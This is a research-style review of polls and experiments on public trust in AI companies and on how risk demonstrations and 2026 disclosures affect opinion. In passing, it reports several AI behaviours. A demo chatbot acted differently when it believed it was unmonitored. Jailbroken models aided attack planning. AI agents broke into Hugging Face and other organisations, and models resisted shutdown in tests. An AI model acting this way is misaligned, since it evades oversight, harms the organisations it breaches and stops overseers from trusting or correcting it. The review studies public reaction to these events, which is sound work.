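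Half an hour with a chatbot may also be too short to change broader beliefs. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports on an AI that researchers had steered to seek a relationship with its users. A month with this AI raised belief that AI is really conscious by 4.9 percentage points, while a single session raised it by 0.9 points, which was not significant. It is unknown whether beliefs about danger also need repeated exposure to change.

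A follow-up study should allow a more direct comparison between reading and experience. In *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger describe a plan to survey 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. One video gives experts' predictions about AI and the economy, and the other simulates meeting AI as a co-worker or a competitor. They have announced the design but no results. The second video would still be a simulation, so viewers would have to trust that real AI behaves as it does in the video.

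### Case reports from legislatures

The evidence on demonstrations for legislators consists of case reports, several written by the organisers. In February 2025, two presenters from MIT gave a five-minute talk and demonstration to groups of congressional staffers. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet as a hospital chatbot that urged severely injured patients to seek emergency treatment. The presenters then told it to minimise costs. The chatbot obeyed in evaluation mode but ignored the instruction when the set-up indicated that nobody was monitoring it. The presenters compared it to a politician who hides his real views until he is in office.

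One presenter later wrote that the staffers were receptive, and that the most memorable response was "that's terrifying". There was no control group or follow-up, so nobody knows whether the event had a lasting effect on the staffers' beliefs or whether it affected their work. They had also chosen to attend an event about the risks of AI.

The staffers in this case saw a smooth result, but the model had behaved inconsistently at first, even at the setting meant to make its output least random, so the presenters had to word their instructions very carefully. The staffers couldn't tell from the result how often a hospital's chatbot would do the same. Viewers could also disagree about what the result meant, because a model that deceives its operators is alarming, but this one did so to send injured people to hospital, which a viewer could reasonably have found reassuring.

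The staffers had to trust the presenters and their host rather than Anthropic. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* reports that teams from 14 universities took part and that visitors tried tools that designed new viruses and faked people's voices. It describes the host as a research organisation that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, partly through advocacy. People who suspect companies of exaggerating may well suspect campaigners of it too.

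The April 2026 demonstration of jailbroken models came from a more neutral source. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security, ran the session with the House Homeland Security Committee. The organisers concealed the models' names, which kept members from judging them by their makers but also kept anyone from repeating the test. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that committee members said the session, which showed how such tools could help someone carry out a bombing or a school shooting, gave them new urgency about regulating AI. NCITE (2026) reported another demonstration on Capitol Hill in September.

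Anthropic gave the same committee a live demonstration of Mythos. An aide told CyberScoop that it had reinforced the urgency of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies, so that they could find and patch flaws before enemies did. This demonstration apparently made people want government to use more AI, while the other made them want to restrict it. The comparison is loose because it rests on a few remarks about different models, but the presenter's choice of what to show may matter as much as whether the audience believes it, and Anthropic sells what the aide wanted agencies to have.

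Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that the nonprofit CivAI used personalised simulations of fraud and disinformation to educate lawmakers and officials, and gave a demonstration to legislative staffers in Sacramento. The article quotes someone calling it "a wake-up call". Personalising the danger is sensible, given that Golin and Rauh changed people's policy preferences with figures about their own occupations. But an enthusiastic remark straight after an event is very weak evidence of persuasion.

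Demonstrations may have more influence on legislators than on people who use advanced AI every day. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that Senate staff can use three ordinary chatbots at work but not agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which carry out whole tasks by themselves. Some staff presumably use agents at home. The rest may see them mostly through examples chosen by a presenter.

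### Who changes their mind?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that demonstrations can win over everyone who dismisses the danger of AI. He imagines a viewer who understands AI well and thinks it won't cause human extinction. When a model does something bad in a demonstration, this viewer can look at the code and training data and say he would have expected it. He thinks the behaviour was equally likely whether or not AI threatens humanity, so he sees no reason to worry more.

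Byrnes thinks this viewer is wrong about extinction, but the demonstration doesn't address the viewer's reasons. The viewer may believe that nobody would be stupid enough to run a dangerous system, or that managers and governments would prevent it. One commenter argued that a capability demonstration can persuade people who doubt that AI will become powerful, but not those who expect it to be powerful and think that it will turn out kind or that humans will keep control.

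The best reply came from another commenter, who thought failed demonstrations had simply been weak. The commenter's example was a man who has never seen a handgun. He follows an explanation of the chemistry but laughs at the idea that such a small piece of metal could hurt him from a distance, until someone shoots an apple out of his hand. Byrnes answered that nothing short of real deaths would persuade some people. The commenter agreed, and said the useful question was what proportion of key government decision-makers a demonstration of a given strength and cost would influence. Researchers could measure that proportion instead of arguing over whether demonstrations work.

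But the gun comparison makes AI demonstrations seem more convincing than they are. The shot shows almost exactly the danger in dispute, and the man holding the apple can check the result himself. Nobody can safely demonstrate an AI taking control of a country. Presenters have to show something smaller and argue that it is evidence of the larger danger, and Byrnes's viewer rejects that argument.

The experiments support parts of both positions. The British ChatGPT users found the model useful and became less worried, so people can accept a capability without becoming concerned. That fits Byrnes's view and counts against the commenter's claim that people who doubt AI's power get "spooked" when they see it. But the Mechanical Turk workers changed their views when they read opposing comments, so at least some people who disagree can be persuaded. Most legislators probably resemble those workers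 more than they resemble Byrnes's expert. The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares is consistent with this, since newcomers changed their views most, although they had seen no demonstration.

Viewers may not connect what they see with policy, a possibility that neither side of this debate mentions. The workers with an algorithmic boss perhaps did not make that connection. A staffer terrified by a hospital chatbot might support stricter rules for hospitals without ever thinking about the companies that build the models.

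Researchers could test these explanations by asking viewers, before a demonstration, what they expect the model to do and what they would conclude if it did. Byrnes points out that an algorithm's behaviour often seems obvious in hindsight, and a written prediction would show whether it was obvious beforehand. If viewers predicted wrongly and still didn't worry more, surprise alone would not be enough to persuade them. One sceptic in the discussion had already said he would change his mind if he saw a natural example of a theoretical failure that he thought rested on a mistake. He added that seeing a model pursue a goal someone had given it would never change his mind.

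## Surveys of trust, suspected motives and concern

Most people form a view of AI companies without watching a demonstration or taking part in an experiment. Surveys can show how common distrust is and whether distrustful people worry more or less about AI, but not why. Pollsters also rarely ask whether people believe a company's evidence. They usually ask whether people trust the company to act responsibly, and someone who doesn't could still believe what its system cards report.

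### Whom people trust

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They asked how much confidence people had in various institutions to develop AI. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military and 44% in tech companies. Each person rated only five of 15 institutions, so about 670 people rated each one, and the gap between universities and tech companies is barely larger than the margin of error. When asked who could manage AI in the public's interest, 41% had confidence in tech companies and 26% in the federal government.

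People had more confidence in "tech companies" in general than in any company that Zhang and Dafoe named, and more than four in ten had no confidence at all in Facebook. The survey came soon after the news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, but a pilot survey in 2017 had already found unusually low confidence in Facebook. Answers to a question about AI companies in general may therefore overstate how much people would trust a specific company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

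More recent figures depend heavily on the question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February about six in ten Americans were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. At most about 40% were confident, close to the 2018 figures. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found much less trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all.

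Trust may have fallen between February and September, but part of the difference probably comes from asking about leaders instead of companies. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters in May. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by an average margin of 20 points, but viewed the chief executives of all eight companies in the survey negatively. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the least unpopular, with a net rating of −3, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic was at −33 and Sam Altman of OpenAI at −51.

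When the same voters were asked which of eight companies they trusted to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure, and Google came first with 10%. The 59% combines people who distrust every company with people who don't know, and the second group may be large. When Slingshot Strategies, a polling and consulting firm, asked Americans in the spring whether they had strong feelings about six AI companies, most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Veleonis, a consultancy that advises business leaders on public opinion, presents the 59% as a failure to earn trust. It sells advice on problems like this, so readers have a reason to discount its interpretation, much as they would an AI company's.

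Distrust of AI companies is also partly distrust of business in general. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people in Britain have a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. An experiment that finds people trust evidence less when an AI company is named as the source would need to compare that drop in trust with the drop from naming, say, a bank.

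Americans don't trust the government much more than they trust AI companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In Veleonis' survey, 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly, yet 58% wanted more federal regulation, so some people apparently want rules even though they distrust those who would write them. This distrust suggests that official tests may not settle disputes about a model, although people may trust a technical institute more than they trust legislators.

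Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. AI researchers at universities were again among the sources they trusted most for guidance on AI safety, along with international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants to slow the development of the most powerful AI, published the results.

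### How people rate AI scientists

People who trust universities may still be wary of AI scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes research, led by Dror Walter, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Thousands of Americans surveyed between 2023 and 2025 rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on several qualities, with higher scores being more favourable. The scores for unintended consequences are on a five-point scale.

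| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56–3.60 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19–3.22 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.26–2.33 | 2.85–2.93 | 2.99 |

On freedom from bias, AI scientists scored 2.79, and the other two groups scored between 3.24 and 3.31. This is the closest survey measure of perceived publisher bias, and it shows that people suspect AI scientists of bias more than they suspect the other groups. But the gap of about half a point is no larger than the gaps in the table, so people seem to have rated AI scientists lower on everything rather than on bias in particular. Walter and his colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to worry about dangerous unintended consequences.

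Someone who fears a technology's consequences may also rate its scientists low on honesty, without any particular reason to doubt what they report. The survey also didn't separate scientists at AI companies from those at universities. Depending on whom respondents had in mind, the low ratings could reflect distrust of companies or of academics, who get the best ratings in other surveys.

Political ideology explained only 2–7% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists, so distrust of AI evidence doesn't yet divide Americans by party as distrust of climate evidence does. Ideology also wasn't significantly related to support for funding AI research, and the usual predictors of support for science funding explained much less about AI than about other fields. Zhang and Dafoe likewise found in 2018 that confidence in the institutions developing AI didn't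 predict whether a person supported developing it.

### The motives people suspect

Many Americans think that AI companies act in their own interest but also have good motives. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults with YouGov in mid-May and listed possible reasons companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities chose gaining more power and replacing human workers, and smaller majorities chose advancing science and medicine and making tasks simpler. Since all four reasons had majority support, many people must believe that companies want both power and medical progress.

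Quinnipiac found in March that only 5% of Americans thought the organisations driving AI represented their interests, while 47%, just short of a majority, said they did not, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The remaining 48% gave some other answer.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a mid-2023 survey that asked 1,099 American adults whether they trusted the makers of large language models, such as OpenAI, to put safety before profit. The paper codes "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and reports a mean of 3.19 and a standard deviation of 2.40. These figures imply that about 49% said no, 22% said yes and 29% were not sure. Distrust was clearly more common than trust, though about half of the sample did not express it. Those who said no may have suspected the companies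 of exaggeration or concealment, or simply thought them careless.

Slingshot Strategies came closer to asking about warnings in *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), for which 1,087 American adults answered questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April. One question quoted Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, calling AI a fundamental existential risk and much more dangerous than nuclear warheads. It ended, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?"

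Most people did not trust Musk to manage the risks of AI. Slingshot Strategies reports that his warnings nevertheless "landed with many respondents", so at least some people believed them without trusting him. Several said it was contradictory to warn about AI while building it. Musk is an awkward test case, however, because people have strong feelings about him that have little to do with AI. When asked about his chatbot Grok, people based their opinions more on how they already felt about him than on the product.

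In the same interviews, a company may have gained credibility by acting against its own interest. Slingshot Strategies told people that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had then blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. People praised Anthropic across party lines, and some treated the blacklisting as proof that it had been right. This fits the research on statements against interest, since the refusal visibly hurt the company. But people heard the story, including the punishment, from Slingshot Strategies, and they were praising Anthropic's conduct. The interviewers did not ask whether they would also believe Anthropic's test results.

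In late April YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 Americans what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. About 32% raised corporate responsibility and trust, mostly negatively. One woman wanted companies kept out of regulation because she didn't trust them to make decisions "not influenced by profits". YouGov's own summary of the interviews was that Americans want AI to earn trust "through proof rather than hype". YouGov says the participants don't represent the country. They had chosen to talk to an AI about AI, which people who avoid the technology would probably decline to do.

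No 2026 poll found so far asks whether people think AI companies' warnings are sincere or self-serving. The simplest useful question might be, "When AI companies describe the dangers of their own models, is the real danger greater than they say, about what they say, or less than they say?" The answers would separate people who suspect concealment from those who suspect exaggeration. A second question could ask whether the companies believe their own warnings, because people who think the danger is exaggerated may still think that engineers sincerely overestimate their models.

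Existing polls limit how many people can hold the purest form of the second suspicion, that AI companies invented the danger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Someone who thought the danger was invented would have no reason to worry about this. So at most about a quarter of Americans can hold that view, and probably fewer, since some of the remaining 27% were presumably unsure. Many more could think that companies exaggerate one kind of danger, such as a model's hacking skill, while worrying about others, such as fake images or lost jobs.

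### What people believe AI can do

Concern about AI is a poor guide to how capable people think it is. Someone may worry because they think AI is very capable, or because they think it makes too many mistakes for the work companies give it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, but only 21% trusted the information it produces most or almost all of the time. About half (51%) said AI was advancing faster than they had expected, which doesn't show whether they welcomed its progress. Gottfried and colleagues asked about that more directly and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

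Bryson Gillette measured belief about capabilities more directly, by asking when AI would be able to do each of 16 things, with "already can" and "never" among the answers. Many people knew that AI could recommend films and translate text, and that it couldn't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew AI could deceive humans, and fewer knew it could act to prevent its own shutdown.

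These last results probably come closest to measuring a credibility gap, because researchers, including some at AI companies, had published evidence of both behaviours. But a person could answer Bryson Gillette's question wrongly either because they rejected the evidence or because they had never heard of it, and the results don't show which. Deciding which answer was correct also took some judgement, because models had resisted shutdown mostly in artificial tests. A person who had read the research closely might reasonably answer that AI couldn't yet do this in ordinary use.

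People with more correct answers were more worried. Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by score into high (24%), moderate (61%) and low (15%) groups. Two-thirds of the high group thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm without proper safeguards, compared with 52% of the moderate group and 30% of the low group. Similarly, 79% of the high group considered potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 65% of the moderate group and 48% of the low group.

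Part of this pattern comes from how Bryson Gillette built the score, which gave people points for saying that AI can deceive humans and resist shutdown. Anyone who believes those things will naturally see more danger. A score based only on harmless abilities, such as translation, would be a fairer test of whether knowledge in general makes people worry.

The groups also differed in whom they trusted. About a quarter (26%) of the high group would trust nobody for guidance on AI safety, a somewhat larger share than in the whole sample, while the low group trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. People who knew of AI's more alarming abilities were thus less trusting, whereas the opposite would be expected if distrust mainly led people to dismiss what companies say about their models.

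They may have learned of those abilities from someone else. The high group got its information from science communicators and traditional news, while the others relied more on social media. A person who hears about a company's test from a journalist she trusts may never think about who ran it. Education could also explain some of the difference, since 53% of the high group had been to college, compared with 22% of the low group.

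People who said they had advanced or expert knowledge, used AI daily or worked in the industry tended to hold views closer to the low group's. Of those working in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of the low group. Some of these workers have a financial interest in unrestricted development, and others may know things that the 16 questions didn't cover.

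ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that nearly six in ten people in a British survey by King's College London agreed with Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Amodei discussed jobs again just after announcing Mythos Preview, and Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) treats those remarks as part of what Altman was mocking as fear-based marketing. Most people in the King's survey evidently didn't dismiss the prediction as a sales pitch.

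The respondents who agreed with Amodei may not have been relying on his word. In the same survey, 57% expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, so many people probably agreed with him because they already thought the same. Everyone was also asked the same question, so the survey can't show whether attaching his name would raise or lower agreement.

### Distrustful and worried

Most Americans both distrust AI companies' leaders and worry about AI, which suggests that disbelieving the companies does not make people complacent. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. A larger majority, 86%, supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development.

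Most people who distrusted the leaders of AI companies were concerned about human survival, and most wanted safety standards. If 74% of people were distrustful and 73% were concerned, at least 74 + 73 − 100 = 47% must have been both, which is about 64% of the distrustful group. The same calculation for safety standards gives at least 81%.

But these totals can't show whether distrustful people worry more than trusting ones. If 47% of people are both distrustful and concerned, then everyone outside the distrustful group is concerned, and distrustful people are less likely to worry than others. If the overlap is 73%, nobody outside that group is concerned, and distrustful people are more likely to worry. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires individual respondents' answers to both questions.

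Bullock and colleagues combined three questions about AI companies from the 2023 survey into an index of trust, and four questions about harm, from personal injury to extinction, into an index of perceived risk. People with less trust tended to see more risk, though there were many exceptions. The correlation was −0.39, where −1 would mean that perceived risk fell in a straight line as trust rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. If both indexes followed a bell curve, about 63% of people with below-average trust would see above-average risk, compared with 37% of people with above-average trust.

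Bullock and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how much one answer differs between people who are alike on the other things measured. They looked at support for slowing AI development through regulation and public campaigns, and for the stronger policy of banning certain advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. The table gives the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in the measure in each row, before and after adjusting for perceived risk.

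| | Slowing AI, without risk | Slowing AI, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

People who distrusted AI companies were more likely to want AI slowed down, and about half of that difference disappeared once Bullock and colleagues accounted for perceived risk. Distrust may make people see more danger, which then makes them want restrictions. The other half of the difference could then come from people who want AI slowed because they distrust the companies, whatever they think of the risk. The association between company trust and support for bans disappeared entirely after the same adjustment, so distrust alone may not be enough to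 make people want a ban.

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only when comparing people with equal trust in companies and in AI, as the positive figures in the table do. Without that adjustment, their index of trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). This is because people who trusted government also tended to trust AI companies, and the two kinds of trust had opposite relationships with support for regulation. The positive relationship for government makes sense, since people who trust it more expect regulation to work.

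Some of the link between company trust and perceived risk also comes from the wording of the questions. One of the three trust questions asked whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. Anyone who says no has more or less said that AI is risky. The index mixes such doubts about competence with doubts about motive, which the question about safety and profits covers. A researcher studying perceived publisher bias would want the correlation for doubts about motive alone, but Bullock and colleagues report only the combined index.

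A tendency to agree with survey statements could also inflate the numbers. The questions about risk and bans all asked people how far they agreed with a statement, and agreeing always meant more worry or more restriction, so someone who tends to agree would score high on both. This tendency seems to have been mild in this sample. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.90 for a statement supporting regulation that slows AI and 3.40 for one opposing it. Without any tendency to agree, the two averages should add up to 8, and their sum was 8.30.

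Quinnipiac may also have encouraged worry by asking how concerned people are that AI could threaten human survival, which raises a frightening possibility and makes "somewhat concerned" an easy answer. The 86% who supported safety standards were told that the standards might slow development, but not that they might raise prices or help China. Some would probably have withheld their support if they had heard this. Slingshot Strategies' questions about AI in war show how much framing can matter. People were mostly sceptical in the abstract, but more approved than disapproved when the question described the military using AI to identify targets in Iran.

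Zhang and Dafoe found that confidence in institutions didn't predict support for AI development. This seems to conflict with Bullock and colleagues' finding, but the two surveys asked about different things, and a person can favour developing AI in principle and still want the present companies to slow down. The surveys were also five years apart, and in 2018 few people had used a language model or heard its makers warn about it. Zhang and Dafoe announced nearly all of their analysis before seeing any data, while Bullock and colleagues tested their hypotheses on an existing survey. The 2018 study therefore had less room to fit its analysis to the data, but its result is less relevant to companies that now publish evidence about their own models.

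None of this establishes that distrust causes worry. As with nuclear power, the fear may have come first, or a third factor could have produced both attitudes. For example, someone who watched social media companies neglect their users' welfare might have concluded both that technology is dangerous and that its makers cannot be trusted.

A company's own warnings could also produce the pattern. When a chief executive says that his product might end civilisation and keeps building it, a listener who believes him has reason both to worry and to distrust him. The people who pointed out this contradiction to Slingshot Strategies may have reasoned this way. If so, their trust was low because they took the warning seriously, and a pollster who recorded only the low trust could mistake them for people who thought the warning was hype.

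## Polls before and after the disclosures and warnings of 2026

To test whether an AI company's warning makes people worry, pollsters need to ask the same question before and after it, though even this isn't conclusive. They had several chances to do so in the summer of 2026, when two AI companies admitted that their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers, and some of the best-known figures in AI then called for the industry to slow down. But most of the best repeated surveys had finished their interviews by then.

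### The disclosures and warnings

On 16 July Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, reported a break-in. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that a group of its own AI agents had probably done it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August.

| Date | Event | Who spoke | Apparent cost to the speaker |
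|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the break-in | The victim | Some, since its defences had failed |
| Late July | OpenAI says its agents had probably broken in | The company responsible | High |
| 30 July | Anthropic says its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests | The company responsible | High |
| 26 August | METR reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | An outsider | None obvious |
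| 5–11 September | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone | A departing employee | High |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for AI development to slow down | A company head | Unclear |

The last column is a judgement, since no pollster seems to have asked whether people thought these statements hurt the speakers. Coxon's is the clearest case, because he gave up his job and, NDTV reported, left before his shares in the company had vested. Amodei's call could cost Anthropic sales, but it could also hold back competitors, so a suspicious reader might see it as self-serving.

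If people more readily believe statements that go against the speaker's interests, the July disclosures should have been more convincing than the April announcement of Mythos Preview. OpenAI was admitting that it had lost control of its agents, and the victim had already confirmed the break-in. Few companies would choose to advertise their agents with such an admission, although a sceptic could still call it a boast, since agents that can break into a real company must be capable.

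### A small rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos began asking in March whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times reports that 36% of Americans said it was in August and 39% in a poll that ended on 20 September, the highest share so far. The newspaper gives no figure for March.

A rise of three points could easily be chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was the same size, the standard error of the difference between them is

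$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{1277} + \frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{1277}} \approx 0.019$$

The 95% margin of error for the change is 1.96 times that, or about 3.8 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise. If the August poll had 4,500 respondents, like some other Reuters/Ipsos polls, the margin would shrink to about 3.0 points and the rise would be borderline significant. Weighting, which pollsters use to make a sample resemble the population, usually widens these margins somewhat.

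Even a real rise would be weak evidence about the effect of the July disclosures, because people could already have heard about them by August, and any effect could already be included in the 36%. The comparison mainly covers the September warnings, and perhaps METR's report, depending on when in August the interviews took place. Many people had at least heard of the warnings, since 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

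Another Reuters/Ipsos question is closer to what Coxon and the others warned about. In a poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes this as roughly the same share as in August 2025. The Mythos Preview dispute, both July disclosures and the September warnings all came between those two polls.

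That is the best evidence so far that the events of 2026 did not greatly change how many Americans fear losing control of AI. It is not conclusive, because a share can fall for ten months and recover in two. "Roughly the same" could also hide a small change. And the question doesn't measure whether people who already feared losing control of AI now fear it more.

Opinion did change on a different question in the same two polls. The share of voters who thought government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike rose from 49% to 57%. So these polls can detect a change of several points, though the companies' disclosures were not about warfare.

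An overall figure can also stay the same while groups move in opposite directions. YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could read the same disclosures, so evidence alone is unlikely to explain the difference. People may have been following their own side's politicians.

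YouGov's results also shifted considerably before 2026. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. MarketingProfs reports that the figure was 36% by late 2024, and YouGov (2025) found that concern had risen again since March 2025. The ten-point fall is much larger than sampling error, though the 2023 question followed two others in the survey, which may have affected the answers. Even if concern rose by several points after a company's disclosure, the timing alone would therefore not be enough to connect the two.

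### Trends that ended before July

The clearest worsening of opinion in 2026 came too early for the disclosures to explain it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026 in its annual survey with Bentley University. The survey had 3,007 respondents in 2025, according to Bentley-Gallup's *Business in Society Report* (2025), and 3,270 in 2026. The eight-point change has a margin of error of about 2.4 points before weighting, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But Gallup conducted the 2026 interviews from 4 to 11 May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face became known.

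Those interviews took place about four weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, which could have contributed to the rise, but a different survey gives little support to that idea. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 39% between 16 June and 19 July. The margin of error for that change is about 3.7 points, so opinion may not have moved at all, but it probably didn't get much worse during the argument over Mythos Preview.

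Auto Remarketing's *Survey* reports that the share of Gallup respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, so the rise in 2026 only brought it back to roughly its 2023 level.

Gallup also asked how well people think AI performs. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who say AI does worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. These results do not establish that people became more worried because they became more impressed. The share who saw more harm than good was almost the same in both years, at 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026. That share fell and recovered in between, and Gallup's comparison does not show what people thought of AI's performance at the low point.

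Over the whole period, more people came to see AI as capable, but the number who saw it as harmful did not grow. This fits the experiment in which British ChatGPT users found the model useful and worried less about it. But it is weak evidence, because the change in performance ratings was small and most of the people who stopped calling AI worse than humans now call it about as good, not better. The ratings also covered driving and giving financial advice, which are very different from breaking into a company's network.

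Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Fieldwork | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
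| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Almost all of the change came in the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT was new to the public and technology leaders issued the first widely reported warnings. The series therefore can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings. Pew asked a longer question about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021, but it used the same wording from December 2022 onward, so the change in wording can't explain the jump.

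Since then the share who are more concerned than excited has stayed between 50% and 52%. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so a two-point rise in a year could easily be due to chance. The question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2025 and is now terrified would give the same answer both times.

### Single polls from September and October

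Several pollsters asked good questions after the warnings but had no earlier answers to compare with the new ones. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 American adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September. About 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain.

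Interviews began the day after Amodei's call to slow down. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) notes that warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the headlines at the time. The warnings may have contributed to the high number, but a Yahoo/YouGov poll reported by Android Central had already found in October 2025 that most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day. The two polls' questions differed too much to show whether the share had grown.

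In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% of people also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Some people must therefore expect a disaster from a technology they think will never be smarter than humans. These views are consistent if they expect AI to destroy humanity through human misuse or a stupid mistake. In that case, a company's proof that its model is highly intelligent would not address their main worry.

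Public First also asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity mean what they say, a question pollsters rarely ask. About half of Americans thought the leaders believed their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, intended to make AI products seem more powerful or important. So the suspicion that critics voiced about Mythos Preview was a minority view in September. It may have been more common in April, before the break-ins and Coxon's resignation, but nobody seems to have asked then.

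People can think a warning is sincere without thinking it is true, so some of those who credited AI leaders with honesty may still suspect them of knowledge bias. The published totals don't show whether people who call the warnings marketing are less worried, but Politico could find out from the answers it already has.

In Politico's poll, 48% of respondents wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days later, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. It also reports that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is close to what OpenAI had disclosed.

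Two polls allow a rough comparison of opinion before and after the disclosures. In February, 63% of respondents to a Pew Research Center survey said AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% said it was developing too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two pollsters used slightly different wording, which could hide a small change in opinion, but a large one would be surprising.

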